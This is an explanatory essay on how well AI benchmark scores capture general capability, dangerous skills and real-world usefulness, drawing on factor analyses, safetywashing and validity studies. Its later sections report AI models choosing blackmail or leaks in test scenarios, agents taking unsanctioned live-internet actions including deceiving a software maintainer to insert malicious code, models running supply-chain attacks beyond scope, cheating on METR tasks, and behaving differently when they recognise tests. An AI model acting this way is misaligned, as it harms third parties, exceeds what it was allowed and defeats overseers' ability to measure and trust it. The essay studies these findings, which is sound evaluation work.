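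The formula assumes that one number can describe all of a model's capabilities, so a model that scores higher than another on a poetry benchmark should also score higher on mathematics, coding and everything else. Ho and colleagues say this isn't true, and that they assumed it to see how well the simplest version would work. The formula also assumes that a good enough model would score 100%, which is impossible on SWE-bench Verified because some of its problems are faulty. And it assumes that a very weak model would score 0%, though guessing would score about 25% on questions with four options.

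On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves account for 81% of the variance in scores on average. That figure is somewhat inflated because the curves were fitted partly to those same scores. In a better test, Ho and colleagues related capability to METR's time horizons using about 60% of the models for which METR had data, then checked the result on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variance in time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Epoch AI has since extended the index to 41 benchmarks and also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering.

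### Evidence for a single dimension

Epoch AI compared about 15 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so models that rank high in one category tend to rank high in the others.

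PCA gives a similar result. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance in the data behind the index. All the main weights are positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. However, Epoch filled in missing scores by averaging those of the five most similar models, which could make the data look more regular than they are.

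*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) had more complete data. Its factor analysis covered 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. An earlier study by the psychologists Ilić and Gignac found that one factor accounted for 66% of the variance across 591 models. These percentages are higher than the human figure, but they don't show that models are more uniform than people, because each depends on which tests and test-takers the researchers chose.

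To see whether the general factor has changed over time, Krakauer divided models into four periods and analysed each separately, using the same four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval (programming).

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
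| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the general factor was strongest when every developer relied on building larger models, and that it weakened when some began training models to reason at length before answering. He acknowledges that his samples are too small to establish this. With only three models, the first component accounts for at least half the variance whatever the scores are, and with four, at least a third. When he added models to a cumulative sample one at a time in order of release, the first component's share stayed above 90% throughout, falling only slightly from a peak of 95.5% in early 2024 to 93.3% at the end.

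### Evidence for several dimensions

The second component in Epoch's data is barely larger than random numbers would produce. It gives positive weights to tasks in which a model acts on its own, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to understanding video and to the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch calls the component "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the scores their formula predicted wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability implied, while on GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than expected and Google's Gemini models did better. The two analyses aren't independent, because both use Epoch's data, but they fit what people already believed about the companies' priorities.

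In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied their method to 4,395 models from a public leaderboard. The analysis used the models' scores on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, which include recognising sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. This time, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared.

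Kearns argues that this factor is mostly a proxy for size. Models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) do better on nearly everything, so an analysis that doesn't account for size will make its effect look like an ability. In his alternative, size influences several capabilities, and those capabilities influence scores along an S-shaped curve. Two large factors replaced the dominant one, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. A third, with 14%, covered much the same tasks as a smaller second factor in the original analysis. Simple tasks such as counting objects depend most on the factor that rises earliest with size, and tasks with many steps depend on the one that rises last.

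His own results give some reason to doubt this. When he kept the S-shaped curve but left size out, he got almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve, rather than the allowance for size, seems to have broken up the factor. Size also accounted for less than half of the variation in the original factor. After he removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. His alternative predicted scores on unseen tasks better than a PCA-based method for 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant. Even if the general factor were just size, it could still be useful for forecasting. If bigger models are better at nearly everything, we have reason to expect them to be better at untested things too.

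The number of factors also depends on how researchers decide how many to keep. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors, including long-document comprehension and social and ethical judgement, in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. One of their criteria was that the factors should together account for 85% of the variance. Haznitrama and colleagues kept only factors larger than random data would produce, which left one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. They would have needed more to reach 85%. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

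A general factor can also mask specialisation. Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and correlated what remained. MATH and GPQA Diamond were still positively correlated (0.59), as were GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), but GSM8K and GPQA Diamond were negatively correlated (−0.80). He interprets the many negative correlations as a sign that the general factor conceals trade-offs between skills. But when all five tests contribute about equally to a component, subtracting it leaves remainders that nearly cancel out, and this alone forces their average correlation to about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. His average was −0.24, so only the differences between pairs are informative, and with 19 models they are weak evidence.

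ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts from the tasks rather than the correlations. A language model follows written rubrics to rate how much each question demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. A tested model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. To predict how the model will do on a new task, a researcher rates the task's demands and compares them with the model's abilities. This is attractive for dangerous tasks because researchers can rate them without anyone carrying them out. However, the scales cover only the demands that their makers thought to include.

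### Tests with the same label

All of this work largely assumes that each benchmark measures the ability it is named for. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of table to test that assumption. If the names are right, a reasoning benchmark should rank models much as other reasoning benchmarks do, and less like benchmarks of other abilities. These two expectations are known as convergent and discriminant validity. The paper applies them to groups of benchmarks because no single benchmark is trustworthy enough to serve as the standard.

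Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The smallest model had half a billion parameters and the largest open one had 685 billion. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. Seventeen covered capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation), and 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as refusal, bias and privacy. They dropped four benchmarks on which the better models' scores were too similar and four more on which scores depended on following the answer format. One of these last four, bAbI, included an instruction to reply with a single word, but 52 of its questions needed two, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

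On the remaining 48, reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another. Only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities. Desai and colleagues checked this by applying item response theory to the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they estimated either one ability per model or a separate ability for each benchmark, and tested which version better predicted answers they had held back. Their measure was the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised that chance by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, 0.002 for two knowledge benchmarks and 0.011 for one of each. A smaller gain means the two benchmarks measure more similar abilities, so mixed pairs were less alike than pairs of knowledge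 benchmarks but slightly more alike than pairs of reasoning benchmarks. High scores in both reasoning and knowledge are therefore closer to one piece of evidence about a model than two.

Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, since scores on benchmarks for refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content often didn't match scores on others of the same name, and many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. A concept like bias may have several largely unrelated parts, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another, much as Ren and colleagues had found in their 2024 study of "safetywashing". This is unsurprising for at least the unsafe-behaviour group, which includes WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological,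 chemical and cyber weapons.

The tests separated refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) more clearly than any other pair of concepts. Models that did well on refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, and the question-level analysis strongly supported treating the two as separate abilities. But a single tendency to refuse, which would raise scores on refusal benchmarks and lower them on over-refusal benchmarks, would also produce a strong inverse relation. The one-ability version of the analysis couldn't represent this, because it assumes that more of the ability improves both scores.

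Benchmarks also tend to agree more when they are scored the same way. Desai and colleagues estimated how strongly a shared concept and a shared format each predicted agreement among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match a reference, and free answers judged by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they reduced the formats to two, judged by a language model or not, the effect of a shared concept disappeared.

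This last result is weaker than it looks. Almost all the refusal benchmarks used a judge and the reasoning and comprehension ones didn't, so the analysis can hardly separate the effect of judging from the effect of testing refusal. A clearer example is a multiple-choice refusal benchmark, which ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests. Similarly, a bias benchmark's scores for gender bias agreed better with its own scores for racial bias than with another benchmark's scores for gender bias.

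BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that developers report when they release a commercial model. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Because BBQ is labelled a bias benchmark, a developer could report progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at reasoning. The same check supported OR-Bench's label as a test of over-refusal, since it agreed far better with other over-refusal tests than with any group of capability tests.

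Desai and colleagues didn't remove the general factor before making these comparisons, and their models ranged from tiny to enormous. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks may agree mainly because some models are much better than others at everything. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024, but both groups also contained weak and strong models.

### Why the correlations can mislead

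Scores on two benchmarks can correlate because newer AI models tend to do better on both. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 5 to 15 because older children have bigger feet and know more words. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and Epoch AI points out that almost any benchmark will put models released so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking of models can differ more from the rankings on other benchmarks.

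Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model's score lay above or below the line. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. With the time trend removed, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. So models that scored above the trend in mathematics still tended to score above it in programming, at least among the 19 he studied.

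Correlations also depend on how much the models differ from one another, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Suppose that across all models, general capability correlates at 0.9 with some particular skill. General capability then accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in that skill, and other influences account for 19%. Now suppose that general capability is spread only a quarter as widely among frontier models. Variance is proportional to the square of the spread, so general capability now contributes 0.81/16, or about 0.05, while the other influences still contribute 0.19. Its share of the total is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.19), or about 21%, and the new correlation is the square root of that, about 0.46.

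In general, if *u* is the narrower spread divided by the wider one, a correlation of *r* becomes *ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²). The formula assumes that the relation is a straight line and that the other influences are as large at the frontier as elsewhere. In this example, the skill depends on general capability just as it did before, but someone who looked only at frontier models might think the two were no longer closely related. The same effect could explain at least part of the fall in Krakauer's table, because by late 2024 the best models were close to full marks on several of his four benchmarks, so their scores on those benchmarks varied little.

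Even a strong correlation that survived these corrections wouldn't reveal its cause. Epoch AI describes two possibilities that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and they rise together because customers want all of them and developers can afford to provide them.

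AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else, whereas early large language models, trained only to predict text, overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become outstanding at mathematics as a result. The large sums that developers spend on specialised training data are also evidence for it, though that training might carry over to other tasks. A benchmark of an unusual skill that no developer had trained for would be a good test, but it is difficult to make because outsiders don't know what the training data contain.

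### Predicting a skill nobody has tested

PCA has already been proposed as a way to classify models under EU law, so it matters how well a general score predicts a dangerous skill that nobody has measured. The range restriction example gives a rough estimate. With a correlation of 0.9 across all models, a prediction of the skill has a standard error of √0.19, or about 0.44 standard deviations of the skill across all models, which makes the 95% margin about 0.85 either way. Among frontier models, 95% of the predictions would lie within 0.44 of their average, so the margin of error is about twice as wide as the differences the score would have to detect.

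A general score could therefore show that a small or old model is probably far behind the frontier at the dangerous skill, but not which of two frontier models is better at it, or whether one of them has crossed a threshold within the frontier's range. A correlation of 0.9 is also a generous assumption, since Epoch found a median of 0.68 between different categories. At 0.68, the margin grows to about 1.4.

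Nobody knows how closely an untested skill correlates with the general average, and some skills don't follow it at all. Haznitrama and colleagues gave at most ten recent models a set of visual puzzles from a human intelligence test, which involve completing a pattern of shapes. The models' puzzle scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average scores on standard benchmarks. This sample of strong models is too small to establish that the two are unrelated, but the average would have been a poor predictor of these models' puzzle scores.

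Whether abilities develop together or separately matters more for judging danger than for most other uses of a general score. If they develop together, a developer can't build a model that is excellent at science in general but very bad at virology, so a high general score is a warning even without a virology test. If each ability needs its own training, a developer might leave virology out, and the general score would overstate the model's danger. Another developer could train a modest model heavily on a single dangerous skill, and the general score would understate the danger.

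Testing even a dozen models, from weak to strong, on a benchmark of the dangerous skill would let a researcher estimate the benchmark's difficulty and slope with the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, then predict other models' scores. A few more tests on models from different developers would show whether some score well above the predicted curve, as Claude did on SWE-bench Verified. The general score is a poor substitute for directly testing those developers' models on the skill.

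## Is a more capable model a more dangerous one?

Even a direct test that shows exactly how good a model is at a dangerous skill leaves out much of the danger, because a model can contribute to harm in two ways. A person can use it to do something harmful, in which case the person has the intention and the model supplies the ability. The model can also do something harmful that nobody asked for, which depends on its propensity to do such things as well as its ability.

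Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, sort the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, all of which are necessary for harm. They count capability benchmarks as evidence of means. Evidence of motive has to come from other sources. For an employee who might misuse the model, these are vetting and security records. For the model itself, they are tests that tempt it to misbehave, past cases of cheating on tasks, and logs of what it has done. Opportunity depends on which systems the company lets the model or the employee reach, and on how closely it monitors them.

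Delaney and colleagues set aside accidents, such as faulty code from a model that wasn't good enough for the task. Accidents should become rarer as models improve, so in that respect a more capable model is safer. Some people expect deliberate behaviour to improve too, since more intelligent humans tend to be more cooperative.

### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how much safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. They used the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects including mathematics, medicine and common sense. The first principal component of these scores accounted for 70.8% of the variance, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. Llama-3 70B, for example, got 4.58, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B got −7.56. They then calculated the rank correlation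 between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark, reversing the safety scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer.

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. A safety benchmark that correlates with capability about as strongly is therefore hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

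| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round refusals) | Three sets of attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
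| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half the safety benchmarks they studied rose with capability. Those scores also rose with the amount of computation used in training, so a company could improve them just by training a bigger model. They call it safetywashing when someone presents such an improvement as progress on safety.

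Calibration shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and the score has two parts:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

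Here *c* is the model's confidence and *p* is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. The first part is the calibration error, and the second shrinks as the model gets more questions right. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Among the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for performance on calibration error alone.

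The lower rows of the table are evidence that models don't automatically behave better as they become more capable. More capable models knew more about ethics, but they did worse in the games and were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge rise with capability and that scores on tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without checking how each benchmark correlates with capability.

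The strongest negative correlation, −0.88, is the least surprising. It is negative because the WMDP score is reversed, and it mostly reflects the usual agreement between two knowledge tests. It still matters for misuse, because these models' hazardous knowledge grew along with their other knowledge without anyone having to train them specifically on weapons.

With only 26 models, chance would produce a correlation beyond about ±0.39 one time in twenty, so most of the jailbreak and bias results are compatible with no relation. The correlations would probably also be smaller among frontier models, because their capability scores span a narrower range. The sycophancy result describes chat models from 2024 or earlier, whose developers may not have tried very hard to prevent sycophancy.

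### Does bad behaviour rise with capability?

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested newer models and measured capability by MMLU and GPQA scores. One test put each model in fictional scenarios and counted how often it chose blackmail or leaked information. Across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, more capable models tended to do these things more often (capability had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding them), though they also tended to do better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60).

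The pattern weakened when Wang and colleagues added 19 models. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was −0.16 across all 40 models and 0.07 among the new ones alone. The correlation with resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34. Neither change was statistically significant, so it's unclear from these data whether the relation differs between the two groups of models or the first estimate was a fluke. The same study contains a clear example of a fluke, a strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks across seven models (−0.64) that disappeared once there were 18 (0.02).

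A model's developer seemed to matter more than its capability. After Wang and colleagues controlled for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in blackmail and leaking, and over half in jailbreak resistance. These figures come from a handful of models per company. Mistral-Large chose to blackmail or leak in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%, even though o3-mini scored much higher on GPQA.

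*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests AI agents for risky behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, also reports almost no relation between capability and safety. Its safety scores had a correlation of about 0.10 with models' ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *PropensityBench* used these ratings to measure capability, whereas Ren and colleagues had included an earlier version of the same leaderboard among their alignment benchmarks and found that it mostly followed capability.

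The safety benchmarks that are independent of capability do not seem to share a common factor of their own. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses Ren and colleagues' data for these benchmarks and reports that many barely correlate with one another, apart from the three jailbreak tests. This fits the finding by Desai and colleagues that even safety benchmarks with the same name often disagree. A good result on sycophancy therefore gives little reason to expect a good result on deception, so testers have to look for each kind of behaviour separately.

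### What strong models did unasked

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with agents built on seven models. The challenge took place inside simulated networks, but AISI had left the agents' internet access on so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

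Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs.

A gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and Sol would arise by chance only about one time in fifty if the runs were independent. They were not, because one agent left messages, accounts and other material on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and no agent tried to break out of its sandbox, the sealed-off part of the computer system where it ran.

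Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but AISI did make the behaviour more likely. In several runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules, although some agents with correct instructions also broke the rules. OpenAI notes that the prompt did not explain how agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The incident is good evidence that these models could do such things without being told to, but a poor basis for estimating how often they would in ordinary use.

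AISI's earlier tests for cheating put the two companies' models in the opposite order. Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Cheating here covers any prohibited or out-of-scope action taken to complete the task.

In September AISI reported on a simulation with no connection to live systems. It gave models a security task and a summary of earlier failed attempts. It then counted how often they went outside the task and carried out a complete supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had again switched off the classifiers. Astra still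 completed such attacks occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

Astra completed more attacks than Sol, but that doesn't necessarily mean it was more willing to attack, because completing an attack also takes ability. If both models had attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, the results would have been almost exactly the same as those observed. These attempt and success rates are invented, but the gap in ability is real. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by a security testing company, describes Astra finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws that Sol missed. AISI also saw a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activity in general from Astra, so ability probably isn't the whole explanation.

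Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person answering the requests could have stopped those attacks by refusing.

OpenAI ran a similar test and got the opposite ranking. Using what it learned when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, it built an evaluation to check whether models went beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement included these figures but not the less flattering independent findings,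 which were in the accompanying system card.

Both results may be correct. After an incident, a developer has every reason to fix that particular failure, and a test modelled on the incident will then show an improvement, whether or not the model has become more cautious in other situations. AISI says that past incidents are useful for designing tests, but that finding failures no earlier model has shown remains an unsolved problem. It says the main limitation of its own results is that models can recognise tests and behave differently in them.

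### Safeguards, access and number of users

Two models with the same benchmark score can also differ in how dangerous they are. Of the models Wang and colleagues tested, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B had almost identical GPQA scores, 33.3% and 33.2%. When asked to carry out harmful tasks with software tools, Mixtral met 76% of the criteria for completing them and Haiku met 19%. Part of the gap could come from skill at using tools, which GPQA doesn't measure, because the harmful-task test counts a failed attempt as safe. Even so, someone who wanted help with a harmful task would probably have got much more from Mixtral.

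Some versions of a model can be more dangerous than others. Delaney and colleagues note that staff at AI companies may have access to versions without the safety filters used in the public version. Testers often measure capability on such a version, so their score reflects what an insider or a thief could use.

How dangerous a model is also depends heavily on who can use it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally from late February 2026 and in April gave it to a few cybersecurity partners, with no plan to make it generally available. Its ability to find and exploit software flaws would have been the same if Anthropic had released it to everyone.

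The number of people who get a model's help with misuse is roughly the number of users, times the share who intend harm, times the share of those whom the safeguards fail to stop. Suppose one user in a million intends harm and the safeguards stop 99% of them. A service with 100 million users would have 100 attackers, and one would get help. If the developer published the same model openly and all 100 removed its safeguards, all 100 would get help. If only 1,000 people had access, the expected number of attackers would be 0.001, even with no safeguards. These numbers are made up, and real attackers would try more than once, but the model's benchmark score would be the same in all three cases.

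Restrictions on one model also lose some of their value once other models catch up. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. People can run open models on their own computers and retrain them. AISI also found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data made open biological models safer, but further training could undo this.

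The harm a model does unasked depends largely on how many tasks people give it and what it can access while doing them. OpenAI presents Astra's better behaviour in the company's own tests as a reason to trust it with more work. But a model that is safer per task can cause more harm in total if people give it more tasks. If a new model overstepped its limits half as often per task as the old one, but customers gave it four times as many tasks, there would be twice as many incidents.

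### Capability as a limit on the worst case

A model that cannot break into a hardened network won't do so, whatever its propensities and however many people ask it to. In 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system is safe because it lacks offensive cyber abilities. The best reason to treat capability scores as relevant to danger is that a model with a higher score may be able to cause harm that earlier models couldn't.

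However, testers can only estimate where the limit lies. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, although a setup error had given both models more initial access than AISI intended.

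AISI describes these results as a minimum for what the models can do. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could improve them. The same must be true of Sol's failures, which show only what it couldn't do alone with one scaffold and one budget. Some agents in the July incident also reused one another's accounts, and several copies of a model working together may manage what a single copy can't.

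The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability has to be made again for each new model, and sometimes for an old model with better tools. It fails once a model has the ability. GPT-6 Astra can compromise a defended network, so any defence of its release has to rest on safeguards, monitoring and the model's behaviour, none of which a capability score gives evidence about.

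## Do benchmark scores predict results in real work?

A model's test score helps us judge how dangerous it is only if the model does about as well in real conditions. Researchers can't check this by letting people attempt attacks, but they can check it on harmless work, where someone eventually decides whether the result was good enough. They have mostly studied programmers, but also scientists and members of the public with medical questions. Many of these studies compare people who use AI with people who don't, so they measure uplift (how much the AI helps) as well as performance.

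### A score in hours

A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark made from real bug reports, doesn't convert into anything an employer or a regulator could count. METR's time horizon is an attempt to give a score a unit from real work. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

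Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch AI's formula. The horizon *h* is the value of *t* at which the chance of success is 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (released August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (released February 2026).

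A model with a 12-hour horizon fails about half the time on 12-hour tasks, so it can't necessarily be trusted with 12 hours of work. If its odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long (β ≈ 0.69), it has odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, at 3 hours, and reaches 99% only on tasks of about 7 minutes. Which figure matters depends on the user. A bank that lets a model change its payment system needs a success rate of around 99%, whereas a criminal who can try again after each failure may accept 50%.

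The estimates for the best models are also very uncertain. To find a model's upper limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones METR had. Lee notes that the confidence interval for its 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours.

The treatment of cheating affected GPT-5.6 Sol's results more than anything else did. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. It detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

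| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows how the same runs can give such different answers. A model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 30 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if testers drop the four cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success, so the estimated horizon is below 30 hours, about 30 hours, or above 30 hours, respectively. Dropping the cheating runs also leaves fewer long tasks for fitting the curve, which is why the middle interval in the table extends to more than five years of full-time work.

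METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The time horizon was meant to improve on scores of that kind. Counting cheating as failure seems right for predicting useful work, since an employer wants the task done. But METR notes that the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat, so even the standard figure partly depends on that wording.

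In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to measuring models by how long tasks take people. He quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every task, which leaves little room for judgement about what a good result would be. The model doesn't have to coordinate with anyone, and few tasks penalise mistakes or require it to economise on a limited resource. Witkin also thinks the people METR timed were too few and too unrepresentative, and concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. His criticisms weaken the estimates in hours more than the ranking of the models, which agrees well with other measures of capability.

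### Would anyone accept the work?

SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to grade fixes, whereas in a real software project a maintainer decides whether to merge them. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 fixes written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. The maintainers also received 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years before, and METR didn't tell them who had written each fix.

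The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. Even after this adjustment, the models' success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. METR's error margins for the 24-point gap are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure is based on 47 fixes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points.

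Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's fixes hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its failures were now matters of quality alone. Someone who needs a harmful program to work once doesn't care whether it is easy to maintain, so the benchmark probably exaggerates a model's usefulness to a maintainer more than its usefulness to an attacker.

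Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after a reviewer's comments, so METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. METR suspects there are similar gaps for other benchmarks that people read as measures of usefulness at work, such as GDPval-AA, which consists of tasks from paid professions. The gap on SWE-bench seemed to be widening by 9.6 points a year, but the estimate fell to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best of their time. The study therefore doesn't show whether the gap is larger or smaller for the models of late 2026.

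### Programmers with and without AI

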